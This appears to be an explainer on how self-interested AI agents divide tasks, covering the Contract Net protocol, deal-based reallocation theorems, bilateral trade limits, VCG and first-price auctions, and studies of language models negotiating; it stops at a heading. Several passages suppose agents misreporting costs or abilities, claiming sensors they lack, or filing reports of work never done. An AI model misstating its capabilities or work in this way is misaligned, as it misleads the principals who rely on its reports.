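# Task allocation and coordination among self-interested AI agents

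## What would it mean for self-interested agents to divide work well?

Task allocation means deciding who does which work. It has become a practical question for AI agents because firms and individuals now run their own agents, and those agents deal with one another. An agent is a program that chooses actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model (software trained on text to predict the next word) that has been given tools and instructions. When one owner runs all the agents, the owner can have a controller, a single program or model, assign the tasks. Agents with different owners may have no shared controller, in which case they have to divide the work through offers, bids and refusals.

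Take three agents. A works for a law firm that needs a contract translated, B for a retailer that needs its sales figures analysed, and C for a software company that needs a program tested. Each firm is a *principal*, the party for whom an agent does a task. Any of the agents could do any of the jobs, but each has time for only one today. The costs, in dollars, are these:

| Agent | Translate the contract | Analyse the sales | Test the program |
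|---|---|---|---|
| A (law firm) | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| B (retailer) | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| C (software company) | 80 | 70 | 60 |

If every agent does its own firm's job, the total cost is 30 + 80 + 60 = 170. Of the six ways to match the three agents with the three jobs, the cheapest has A analysing the sales figures, B translating the contract and C testing the program, for a total of 150. A is the best translator of the three, but it beats B by only 10 on the contract and by 30 on the sales figures, so using A for the sales figures saves more.

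Suppose each job is worth 120 to the firm that needs it. *Welfare* is the total value of the work minus the total cost of doing it; payments between agents cancel out. Welfare is 360 − 170 = 190 when the agents keep to their own jobs and 210 in the cheapest arrangement. That arrangement is *efficient*, meaning that no other allocation has higher welfare. Welfare defined this way doesn't depend on who ends up with the money. Welfare economists also study measures based on how well off the worst-off member of a group is, and those can rank the same allocations differently.

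Anyone with the whole table could assign the jobs, but nobody has all nine numbers. Only A or its owner knows the first row, and only B or its owner knows the second. An old argument for markets over central planning rests on the fact that knowledge is scattered in this way. An agent's *private information* is what it knows about its own costs, skills or tasks that others do not. A controller could ask for it, but each agent's answer would affect its own workload and pay, so the agent may have a reason to misreport. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes people doing the same: insurers claim high costs to raise the price of a policy, and people who would benefit from a joint project understate their benefit to pay less towards it.

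### Self-interest without greed

An agent that shades its answers in this way need not be greedy. In game theory, the mathematical study of how independent agents interact, a self-interested agent has its own description of which states of the world it likes and acts on it. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, add that such an agent need not want to harm others or care only about itself. In software, self-interest most likely comes from loyalty to whoever the agent represents. In an example from Rasmusson and Janson, a personal travel agent program should protect its client, not negotiate to maximise the airlines' profit. If A asks the retailer for a high price, it may be properly serving the law firm, whose interests conflict with the retailer's.

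Language models complicate this picture because developers cannot be sure what objective a trained model pursues. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites some experiments in which models behave like expected-utility maximisers and others that cast doubt on whether models have stable preferences. Contract and auction theory can handle an agent whose goals differ from its owner's, as long as the agent acts on them consistently, but it is much less useful when the agent's goals change with the wording of a prompt.

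### Why honest costs are hard to get

To reach the efficient allocation from the starting point, A and B must swap jobs. A would then spend 50 instead of 30, and B would spend 40 instead of 80. Without a payment, A should refuse, even though the swap saves the group 20. If B pays A between 20 and 40, neither loses, and C's position does not change. Such a deal is *individually rational*, meaning it leaves every participant at least as well off as if it had stayed out.

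Now A names the least it would accept for the swap, and B names the most it would pay. If B's figure is at least as high as A's, they swap at a price halfway between the two. Economists call this a double auction. Honest answers are 20 and 40, which give a price of 30 and a gain of 10 each. If A asks for 36 while B is honest, the price rises to 38 and A gains 18. If B offers 30 while A is honest, the price falls to 25 and B gains 15. But if A asks for 36 and B offers 30, there is no deal, and they lose the combined gain of 20 even though each made a sensible choice given what it knew.

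The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates the general case with a piano that Erika might sell to Peter. If Erika asks for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses only the sales that were barely worth making and gets a better price on all the others. Peter has a similar reason to offer less than it is worth to him. Suppose each one's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each names a price that is a linear function of that valuation. In the best outcome then open to them, a sale takes place only if Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. It follows that 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but since these are the sales with the least to gain, only about 16% of the total gain is lost.

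That outcome is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A game can have several equilibria. In one equilibrium of the deal between A and B, A asks for 30, B offers 30, and the swap goes through. In another, A asks for 60 and B offers nothing. A could then get a deal only by taking on the extra work for free, and B could get one only by paying 60 to save 40, so neither changes its strategy and welfare stays at 190.

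The *price of anarchy* is the welfare in the worst equilibrium as a share of the best achievable welfare, here 190/210, or about 90%. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou began this line of study in 1999, according to *Why Study the Price of Anarchy?*, by asking how much worse off selfishness makes us. When the quantity at stake is cost, the convention is to divide the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible cost, which gives one or more. A bound on the ratio holds for every equilibrium, so nobody has to predict which one the agents will reach. But Roughgarden (2015) warns in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that the bound means little if they reach none. Agents may fail to settle on the same one of several equilibria, or finding an equilibrium may take too much computation. Roughgarden proved that many known bounds also cover agents that merely learn from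 repeated play.

A *mechanism*, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz used the word, is a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. It is *truthful*, or incentive-compatible, if an agent does best by reporting its private information honestly. The halfway price is not truthful, but a fixed price is. If somebody posts a price of 30 in advance and A and B can only say yes or no, neither can move the price by lying. But whoever posts the price does not know the costs either. If the price had been 45, B would have declined, and a worthwhile swap would have failed even though everyone was honest. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side of a two-party trade knows the other's valuation, no mechanism with voluntary participation and no outside subsidy can, in general, secure every trade worth making.

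### The Contract Net protocol

Computer scientists needed a way for machines to divide work without a central scheduler long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) gives the best-known answer, a set of rules for the messages that processors in a network exchange. Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors and processors that together maintain a map of vehicle traffic.

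A node (one machine in the network) with a task to give out becomes the task's manager and sends an *announcement*, which contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. In the traffic example, node 25 has processing power but no sensors. Its announcement requests signal data, limits bidding to nodes with sensors in a certain area, and requires each bid to give the bidder's position and the name and type of every sensor it has.

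Each eligible node ranks the announcements it has received and, once it is idle, sends a *bid* on the one it prefers. Sensor nodes prefer the nearest manager, and they wait until just before the deadline to bid in case an announcement arrives from a closer one. Node 42's bid gives its position and lists three sensors. The manager ranks the bids and sends node 42 an *award*, which here tells it to use two of the three sensors. Node 42, now the contractor, does the work and sends back a *report*, either an interim one with partial results or a final one.

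Manager and contractor are roles, and a node often plays both at once. A contractor can split its task and announce the pieces, becoming a manager itself. Bidders choose among tasks, and managers choose among bidders. No single machine's failure can stop the whole process. If a contractor breaks down, its manager announces the task again.

All the nodes contribute to the same map, so node 42 has no reason to lie about its sensors. Its bid describes what it can do and names no price. Without a common purpose, nodes could still exchange the same four messages, but the contents would be less trustworthy. A node with its own owner needs some reason to bid at all. It may claim a sensor it lacks to win a well-paid job, or hide one to avoid a job it doesn't want, and its final report may describe work it never did.

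Sandholm (1993) observed that the original agents "were totally cooperative" and that Smith had not specified how they should decide what to bid and whom to choose. Sandholm proposed a pricing rule and tried it on delivery routes, with each agent representing a dispatch centre and the centres belonging to different companies. A centre that wants to pass on a delivery calculates how much it would save by dropping it and announces that figure as the most it will pay. The announcement goes only to centres whose main area of operation includes the delivery's destination. Each calculates its marginal cost, the extra expense of fitting the delivery into its own routes, and bids that amount if it is lower than the announced figure. The lowest bid wins, provided the announcing centre still saves money by accepting it. Rival companies have a reason to take part because a contract should leave neither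 side worse off if the cost estimates are right.

The rule gives Sandholm's programs no reason to bid honestly. They bid their estimated cost because he wrote them to. A centre that expected to have by far the lowest cost could bid above that cost and keep the difference, just as A did with the retailer.

### What an agent is today

A modern agent is built around a language model. Hadfield and Koh describe its layers as a model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, further training that shapes the model's behaviour, and a system prompt of standing instructions that users generally do not see. The agent takes a broad request, makes a plan and carries it out. To do this, it needs tools, such as a search engine, a database or a place to run code, and a budget of money, time or computation that its owner lets it use.

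Each of these parts makes skill and cost vary from task to task. Larger models can manage more complicated work but need more computation for each word they produce, and a developer can train a model to excel in one field. Two agents with the same model can still differ widely if only one has access to the retailer's sales database. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025), which adapts ideas from the Contract Net to language-model agents, counts computation, time and fees for outside services when an agent does a job itself. When the agent hires another, it counts the quoted price, delay, data transfer, the work of integrating the result, and the risk of relying on an unfamiliar agent. So each number in a real table of costs is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. In a trial on 240 tasks with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, outsourcing on this basis cut costs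 by 20.3% when the agents occasionally tried an option at random, but by only 1.9% when they didn't. This suggests that the estimates alone directed little work to cheaper agents.

Agents can connect through two open standards. The Agent2Agent protocol lets one agent read another's "agent card", a file that lists its skills and address, then give it a task and track the task until it ends (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, lets an agent use outside tools and data sources.

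### Three troubles with ability

So far we have assumed that A knows its own costs, but an agent may also misjudge its own ability. Suppose A believes that it can analyse the sales for 50, but half its attempts fail and it has to start again. A finished analysis then costs 100 on average, and the swap with B raises the total cost from 170 to 200. A truthful mechanism does not prevent this, because A honestly reports what it believes. Avoiding the mistake depends on *calibration*, the match between an agent's stated probabilities of success and its actual success rate.

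If A knows about the failures and still advertises the analysis at 50, it is misstating its ability, which is a different problem. A *capability claim* is what an agent or its provider says the agent can do, and the party making it often has something to sell. Ghumare advises builders that the examples in an agent card are "closer to product copy than to documentation", and the card doesn't come with a test of its claims. An agent may also understate its skill to avoid a job or to charge more for it. Because the agent knows the truth in these cases, better payment rules may lead it to report accurately, but no payment can make an agent report what it has never found out.

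Ability can also change after everyone has measured it correctly. Say the law firm moves A to a new model, and A's cost of testing the program drops from 90 to 20. The efficient allocation now has A testing, B translating and C analysing the sales, for a total of 130. C has to change jobs even though nothing about C has changed. If the agents keep the old allocation, they spend 20 too much. A's *reputation*, the record of past results that others consult before they deal with it, still reflects the old model's work.

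## Can agents reach the best division of work by striking deals?

The swap between A and B was a single voluntary deal. Agents could keep making such deals, handing tasks to one another for a payment whenever everyone involved gains, until none are left. No agent needs to see the whole table of costs, because each compares a proposed deal only with its own costs. Whether they reach the efficient allocation depends largely on how much a single deal may include.

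For example, two courier companies might each have their own agent. Agent 1 holds task a, delivering a parcel to an address near agent 2's depot, and agent 2 holds task b, delivering one to an address near agent 1's depot. Either company would have to hire a second van to deliver both parcels.

| | Task a alone | Task b alone | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

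At the start the total cost is 10. If agent 1 hands a to agent 2, agent 1 saves 5, but agent 2's cost rises by 7, from 5 to 12, which brings the total to 12. Agent 1 would pay at most 5 and agent 2 would want at least 7, so they cannot agree on a price. Handing b to agent 1 fails for the same reason, so agents that can move only one task at a time stay at 10. If they can swap a and b, the total falls to 2, and each saves 4 without any payment.

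Two handovers in a row would have the same result as a swap, but one of the agents would have to accept a loss in between. Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 5 to take a. Agent 2 is now 2 worse off and needs agent 1 to take b. Agent 2 would save 11 by handing over b, so agent 1 can charge almost 11 to take it, and at any price above 9 agent 2 ends up worse off than when it started. An option to cancel the first contract for a fee would make this less dangerous. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, compares an agent that refuses such a step to a person who ignores a chain letter offering more money later in return for money now. An agent may also lack the computing power to look far enough ahead to see the gain.

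### Sandholm's contract types

Sandholm, who wrote the pricing rule for rival delivery centres, later classified contracts by the tasks they transfer. Any of these contracts may include a payment.

| Contract type | What changes hands |
|---|---|
| Original (O) | One task, from one agent to another |
| Cluster (C) | Several tasks, from one agent to another |
| Swap (S) | One task in each direction between two agents |
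| Multi-agent (M) | Tasks among three or more agents, with at most one going from any agent to any other |
| OCSM | Any combination of these in a single all-or-nothing contract |

A *local optimum* is an allocation that no permitted deal can improve, even though a better allocation exists. The couriers' starting point is a local optimum for original contracts, but a swap improves on it. Other situations call for a cluster. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which agent 1 holds two items that are worth 7 to it together but only 2 and 3 separately. Agent 2 values either item alone at 3 and the pair at 8. If agent 1 sells one item, it loses 4 or 5 and agent 2 gains only 3. If it sells both, it loses 7 and agent 2 gains 8, so both benefit at a price of 7.5. The items could also be profitable jobs that are easier to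 do together.

Multi-agent contracts help when no deal between two agents would. Suppose three agents sit in a ring, and each can do its own task for 5, its right-hand neighbour's for 1 and its left-hand neighbour's for 20. No agent has time for two tasks. Any swap between two agents raises the total from 15 to 26, but if each agent does its right-hand neighbour's task, the total falls to 3.

Sandholm showed that each of the four simple types avoids some local optima that the other three do not. Agents that can use all four may still get stuck, for instance when the only improvement is for one agent to give another two tasks and take one back. OCSM contracts remove every local optimum.

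### Why unrestricted deals end at the best allocation

Endriss, Maudet, Fariba Sadri and Francesca Toni gave a short proof of Sandholm's result, using a slightly stricter definition of individual rationality under which every agent whose tasks change must be strictly better off after payments. They proved that if there are finitely many agents and tasks, and agents can pay one another and strike deals of any size, then any sequence of individually rational deals eventually ends at an allocation with maximal welfare.

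The proof rests on a lemma: some set of payments makes a deal individually rational if, and only if, the deal raises welfare. Suppose everyone who takes part gains after payments. Payments between agents add up to zero, so the gains before payments must add up to more than zero, which means that welfare has risen. Now suppose instead that a deal raises welfare by some amount G among n agents. Let each agent pay

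its own gain before payments − G/n,

where a negative figure means that the agent receives money. These payments add up to zero, and every agent ends up ahead by G/n. In the example with two items, the gains before payments are −7 and 8, so G is 1 and each agent should end up 0.5 ahead. Agent 2 therefore pays 7.5, the price given above.

The theorem now follows. Every deal raises welfare, so the agents can never return to an allocation they have left, and because there are finitely many allocations, they must eventually stop. They cannot stop at an allocation with less than maximal welfare, because a single deal from there to the best allocation would raise welfare, and by the lemma some payments would make that deal acceptable to everyone.

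The theorem holds for *any* sequence of deals. Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that it may look "almost trivial", because one enormous deal could rearrange everything at once. But poor early deals cannot prevent the agents from reaching the best division later, and if they run out of time halfway, they have still gained something. The theorem depends on payments. Without them, agents can still reach an allocation in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but its welfare may be well below the maximum.

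The theorem also requires each agent to know what every bundle of tasks would cost it, and 20 tasks make more than a million bundles. An agent doesn't have to know anyone else's costs, but the proof assumes that if suitable payments exist, the agents will find them and nobody will block the deal by holding out for more.

### The price of unrestricted deals

Original contracts, the simplest kind, are enough to reach maximal welfare when the cost of a bundle is the sum of the costs of its tasks. If the allocation is not the best, some agent must have a task that another could do at lower cost, and both can gain from a deal that hands over that one task. The couriers' costs don't add up this way, because the parcels cost 5 and 1 separately but 12 together. Neither do those of a software agent that has read a company's code to fix one bug and can then fix the next with less work.

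When the cost of doing several tasks together differs from the sum of their separate costs, agents may need a deal of almost any shape. Endriss and colleagues prove that for nearly every deal, there are preferences and a starting allocation that make it the only way to reach the best allocation. In their proof, the deal leads from the second-best allocation to the best, so no other deal raises welfare. The only exceptions are deals that split into separate parts involving different agents, because the agents can carry out each part by itself. Sandholm's version of the result had overlooked these exceptions. A market that limits the size of deals therefore can't guarantee the best allocation. But without limits, agents have an enormous number of deals to consider. Ten agents with ten tasks have 90 possible single handovers at any moment, but there are ten billion possible allocations.

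Even if small deals do lead to the optimum, the route can be extremely long. Dunne illustrates this with two agents and four items. Agent 1 starts with nothing and should end up with items 1, 2 and 4, which would take three transfers if the agents put up with temporary losses. Dunne chooses the values so that welfare rises by one at each step of a particular route and is zero everywhere off it. Along that route agent 1 holds, in turn:

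nothing → 1 → 1, 3 → 1, 2, 3 → 2, 3 → 2, 3, 4 → 2, 4 → 1, 2, 4

This takes seven deals, and item 1 changes hands three times. The route has no shortcuts because any two allocations that are not adjacent on it differ by at least two items. With m ≥ 7 items, such a route can require at least (77/256) × 2ᵐ − 2 deals. For 20 items that is 315,390 deals, although agents that accepted temporary losses would never need more than 20 transfers.

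Letting more agents into each deal does not solve the problem. For any k of three or more agents, Dunne constructs a change that k agents can make in one deal, but that takes exponentially many deals if only k − 1 can take part at a time and is impossible if only k − 2 can. With four agents and 60 items, one deal among all four replaces at least 1,023 deals among three. Dunne also cites a proof that, even for two agents, it is NP-hard to tell whether a sequence of individually rational single transfers exists, so computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case.

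These are worst cases, and Dunne concedes that the longest routes depend on highly artificial values. In the more natural case where an extra item never makes an agent's holding less valuable, the proven minimum for 20 items drops to 613 deals, though it still grows exponentially. Agents with limited time may do better settling for a good local optimum. When Martin Andersson and Sandholm compared the four simple contract types in simulations, original contracts reached the highest welfare when there were many agents per task, and cluster contracts did when there were few.

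### When costs are private

In all of this, no agent has hidden anything. A and B missed a worthwhile swap in the previous section because both shaded their answers, and Endriss and colleagues warn that their theorem does not apply if agents behave like that. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, worked out how much damage this must do in the smallest possible case, a sale of one object by one agent to another. For a task, let v be what agent 1 would save by getting rid of it and c what it would cost agent 2 to do it. The handover is worth making if v is greater than c. The theorem has these conditions:

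- Each agent knows its own figure exactly, but only knows how likely the other's possible figures are.
- The two figures are statistically independent.
- Each figure can fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can say beforehand whether the handover is worthwhile.
- Both agents care only about their average gain.

Under these conditions, no mechanism can meet all four of these requirements: honest reporting is an equilibrium, neither agent expects to lose by taking part, no outside money is needed, and the task changes hands exactly when v exceeds c. The theorem also covers free-form haggling. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one could build a mechanism that collects both agents' figures and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Honest agents would get the same result from this mechanism as from haggling.

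An efficient rule can give agents no reason to lie, but it runs at a loss. Agent 1 reports the saving v it would get from handing over a task, and agent 2 reports the cost c of taking it on. If v is larger than c, the task changes hands, agent 1 pays c, and agent 2 receives v. Neither agent's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But agent 2 receives more than agent 1 pays, and somebody must supply the difference. If v and c are independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the difference averages 1/6 for each pair of agents that meet, which equals the average net gain from the handovers. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no efficient mechanism can work with a smaller subsidy.

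Without a subsidy, the agents must forgo some worthwhile handovers. In this uniform case, which is also the case of Erika's piano, v must exceed c by at least 1/2 on average among the handovers that go ahead. If every worthwhile handover went ahead, the average would be only 1/3. The cheapest way to raise it is to drop the handovers with the least to gain. If the agents drop all those with a gain below t, the remaining ones have an average gain of

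t + (1 − t)/3,

which reaches 1/2 when t is 1/4, the same margin as for the piano. The average gain for each pair falls from 1/6 to 9/64, which is 27/32 of the maximum, or about 84%.

Agents can achieve this by splitting the difference, as A and B did. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which agent 2, whose cost is c, asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and agent 1, whose saving is v, offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.30 and the saving is 0.50, agent 2 asks for 0.45 but agent 1 offers only 0.42, so they make no deal and lose a gain of 0.20. If the saving is 0.60, the offer rises to 0.48 and the deal goes through. No equilibrium of any other voluntary bargaining game does better on average.

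The result depends on the figures being spread over a range. If the cost can only be 1 or 4 and the saving only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile handover, and nobody has a reason to lie. With other distributions the loss can be greater than 16%. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible mechanism always secures at least half of the available gain, and that for some distributions it secures hardly more than half. Earlier work had only placed this worst case between 32% and 74%. The guarantee is for a mechanism tailored to the distributions of cost and saving, which whoever runs a market for new kinds of agents may not know. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists a series of proofs that the loss vanishes as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, which is an argument for auctions.

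### Deals between language models

Language models don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies, so they could do better or worse than these figures. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models, all now superseded, haggled over 600 products in every combination of buyer and seller, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent knew only its own limit price. When a worthwhile deal existed, the models reached agreement in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and its role. The best equilibrium in the uniform case above completes only 56% of worthwhile deals, but the comparison is loose because Bergemann and colleagues drew the limit prices differently.

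In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any sale meant a loss for at least one side. OpenAI's o3, as the buyer, still persuaded GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5% of these cases. Such sales lower welfare, and the convergence theorem assumes that agents always refuse them.

Private information is only one obstacle, because agents that can see each other's values can still miss some of the possible gain. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten recent models in *Who Should Know What?*. Two copies of a model exchanged units of two goods, and each copy knew either only how the other ranked the goods or the exact values the other placed on them. GPT-6 Sol's share of the maximum gain fell from 98% with rankings to 91% with exact values, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72% to 86%. The models whose share fell also made more counteroffers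 that increased their own gain but reduced the total. In one conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew the exact values, exchanging two units of each good would have produced the largest total gain, but one copy got two units for one, and the pair ended up with 75% of the maximum.

The lack of money probably explains part of this loss. The agents could trade only goods for goods, so one that wanted a bigger share had to distort the exchange. With payments, it could have asked for a higher price and left the best exchange intact. But agents can still lose gains by pushing for a better price. When Erdogan and colleagues had three buyers and three sellers name prices and split the difference, showing everyone the exact values cut the realised gain from 95% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less.

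With ten goods instead of two, however, exact values helped nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's share rose from 64% to 80%. Good deals were harder to find, as one would expect with more possible allocations, and the benefit of the extra information outweighed the harm from the hard bargaining it encouraged.

In these experiments, every agent knew exactly what each item was worth to it, as the theorems assume. Real agents have to estimate their costs. If A underestimates the cost of analysing the sales figures, as in the previous section, its swap with B raises the total cost. Once A discovers its mistake, it will pay B to swap back. Deals based on wrong estimates can lower welfare and repeatedly return agents to earlier allocations, and then neither the lemma nor the convergence theorem holds.

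## How much is lost when agents bid for tasks strategically?

Two agents bargaining in private miss some worthwhile deals because each can ask for a little more and usually still get the deal. In an auction, an agent that asks for too much may lose the job to a rival. How much welfare the agents still lose depends largely on the payment rule and the strength of the competition.

Suppose a company needs a report, and three agents could write it at costs of 4, 6 and 9. In a *second-price* procurement auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, the lowest bidder gets the job, and the company pays the winner the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their costs, the agent with cost 4 wins and receives 6, for a profit of 2.

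The winner's own bid has no effect on its pay. The agent with cost 4 would still receive 6 if it bid 1 or 5, but if it bid 7, it would lose the job and its profit. The agent with cost 6 could win by bidding 3, but it would then receive 4 and lose 2. An agent profits from the job only when the lowest competing bid is above its own cost, and by bidding its cost it wins in exactly those cases. Honest bidding is therefore best whatever the others bid, so no agent needs to guess its rivals' costs.

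### Several tasks at once

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) rule extends this idea to many tasks. Each agent reports its cost for every task, and the platform chooses the allocation with the highest welfare according to those reports. It then pays each agent its reported cost plus the amount by which the agent's presence raises welfare. In the auction for the report, the winner's presence lowers the cost from 6 to 4, so the winner receives 4 + 2 = 6.

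Suppose a platform buys the three jobs from the first section, each worth 120. In the best allocation, A analyses the sales figures for 50, B translates the contract for 40 and C tests the program for 60, so welfare is 210. Without A, B and C would still translate and test, but nobody would analyse the sales figures, and welfare would be 140. A therefore receives its cost of 50 plus the 70 it adds to welfare, or 120. The same calculation gives 40 + 60 = 100 for B and 60 + 60 = 120 for C.

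An agent's profit under this rule is the total welfare, calculated with its true costs, minus the welfare the others could reach without it. The agent cannot change the amount subtracted. Reporting honestly makes the total welfare as high as possible, because the platform then maximises that quantity. If A claims that the analysis would cost it 75, the platform has it translate the contract instead and pays it 80, so A's profit falls from 70 to 50.

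To get honest bids here, the platform pays 340 for work that costs 150, because there is no spare agent to replace any of the three. The jobs are worth 360, so the platform still gains 20, but agents that trade tasks among themselves may have no such margin. The subsidised handover in the previous section is the VCG rule for a single trade.

The platform must also find the best allocation, then find it again with each winner left out in turn. This soon becomes hard when the cost of a task depends on what else an agent is doing. Using a shortcut that finds a good allocation instead of the best one can remove the reason to bid honestly, because the argument above assumes that the platform maximises welfare. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents buying services that share computing capacity. A fast greedy method finds the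 best allocation if, for any two shared resources, the groups of services that use them are either separate or one inside the other. When two groups overlapped only partly, the method missed the best allocation in 14.7% of the rounds with heavy demand, and honest bidding was no longer safe under the same conditions.

Bidders also have to trust whoever runs the auction. The company that wants the report could invent a bid of 4.50 and pay the winner that instead of 6, and the winner could not tell without seeing the real bids. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that the VCG rule does not make the operator trustworthy or stop groups of agents from coordinating their reports.

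### When the goal is to finish soonest

The VCG rule maximises total welfare, but a principal with a deadline may care more about when the last task ends. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten agents, and an agent's cost is the time it works. One agent takes 59 minutes per task and the others take 60. The VCG rule gives all ten tasks to the faster agent, because that minimises total working time. That agent finishes after 590 minutes, whereas giving each agent one task would finish them all in 60.

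With n agents, the VCG rule can take up to n times as long as necessary. It can't do worse, because the total work in the fastest schedule is at most n times that schedule's length, and the VCG allocation never involves more total work. In 1999 Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen conjectured that no truthful rule could guarantee a better ratio without making some choices at random. For two decades, researchers could prove only much weaker limits, until Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. Their result holds even with unlimited computing power, so the loss comes entirely from requiring the rule to be truthful.

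The proof uses tasks that only two agents can do in a reasonable time: a central agent and one of the n − 1 others. Each of the others needs time z for its task. Under a truthful rule, the central agent keeps a task if it reports a time below some threshold, which may depend on all the other reports. For any truthful rule with a ratio of n or better, Christodoulou and colleagues find a case where these thresholds add up to about (n − 1)z and the central agent gets every task when it reports times just below all of them at once. It then works for about (n − 1)z, although the others could have finished in z. Adding a task that takes z and that only the central agent can do brings its total to about nz, while the best schedule still takes z.

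Randomised rules roughly halve the worst-case ratio when there are many agents. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proves that, for n agents, no randomised rule can guarantee a ratio below (n + 1)/2 if it must make honesty the choice that maximises each agent's average profit. An existing rule guarantees (n + 5)/2. For ten agents, these ratios are 5.5 and 7.5, compared with 10 for rules that don't use randomness.

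These are all worst cases, and they arise only when agents have different relative skills. If one agent is twice as fast as another at every task, a truthful rule can achieve the earliest possible finish. Agents with different specialities gain the most from dividing the work well, but no truthful rule can guarantee them a schedule close to the fastest.

### Why a better agent may bid too low

In a *first-price* auction, the winner pays or receives exactly what it bid. The winner can check the price, and the platform can set it without a complicated calculation. But an honest bid earns no profit, so agents have a reason to shade their bids.

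In some proposed markets, agents bid for the right to do a task, and the highest bidder pays for that right and then collects a reward for the result. An agent's value for a task is the reward it expects minus its cost of doing the work. Suppose an agent values a task at 10, and its rival is equally likely to bid 1 or 8.

| The agent's bid | Chance of winning | Profit if it wins | Average profit |
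|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Just above 8 | 100% | About 2 | About 2 |
| Just above 1 | 50% | About 9 | About 4.5 |

The agent does best by bidding just above 1, so it loses whenever the rival bids 8, which happens half the time. If the rival values the task at 9 in those cases, welfare is 9 instead of the 10 it would have been had the agent won.

Shading does no damage if all bidders shade in the same way, because the bidder with the highest value still bids highest. This happens in equilibrium when all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. In the example, the stronger agent bids almost 9 below its value, while its rival bids only 1 below. The example is not an equilibrium, since a rival that expected a bid of just over 1 would bid less than 8. But similar misallocations also occur in equilibrium when some bidders tend to have higher values than others.

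### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examines how much strategic bidding matters when AI agents bid for users' prompts. It starts from the known result that every equilibrium of a first-price auction for a single task achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, of the best possible welfare. This holds even if the bidders' values are related, as when some prompts are hard for every model.

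To see why, imagine that a bidder with value v tries a random bid t between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, choosing each t with probability density 1/(v − t). If the highest rival bid is p, the random bid wins whenever t is above p, and it then earns v − t. Its average profit is at least

∫ (v − t) × 1/(v − t) dt, from p to (1 − 1/e)v, which equals (1 − 1/e)v − p.

In equilibrium, no bidder can gain by switching to such a random bid, so its actual strategy must earn at least as much on average. On each task, the random bid would earn the bidder with the highest value at least (1 − 1/e)v − p on average, and would earn the others at least zero. The bidders' profits therefore add up to at least (1 − 1/e)v − p on average. Welfare is these profits plus the winning bid, which goes to the platform. Since p is never more than the winning bid, average welfare is at least (1 − 1/e)v.

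Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu proved in 2023 that the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or 86.5%, if the bidders' values are independent. Models' values aren't independent overall, because an easy prompt is easy for most of them. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the higher guarantee still holds approximately if the values are nearly independent once everyone has seen the prompt. In their data, the prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, on average, and adding a rival's value explained only another 5%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the values are as close to independent as the theorem requires.

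Their main new result concerns close competition. Let M be the average value of the best bidder, and suppose that at least two bidders always value the task at aM or more, where a is between 0 and 1. Trivedi and colleagues call this a *competitive floor*. Every equilibrium then secures at least this share of the best welfare:

(1 − 1/e) + a/e

If a is 0.5, the guarantee is 82%, and if a is 1, there is no loss. The proof first shows that the winning bid cannot be below aM. If it sometimes were, two bidders with values of at least aM could each raise their bid to slightly more than the lowest winning bid. They cannot both be winning already, so at least one of them would gain. Welfare is therefore at least aM, and by the argument with random bids it also includes at least 1 − 1/e of the remaining M − aM. The total is aM + (1 − 1/e)(M − aM), which is the formula above multiplied by M.

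The guarantee is weaker when the floor sometimes fails, because bidders shade their bids more when they might face no serious rival. If a given number of models reach 90% of M on at least 90% of tasks, the guarantee stays at about 63% with two such models, but rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen.

### A simulated market with 110 models

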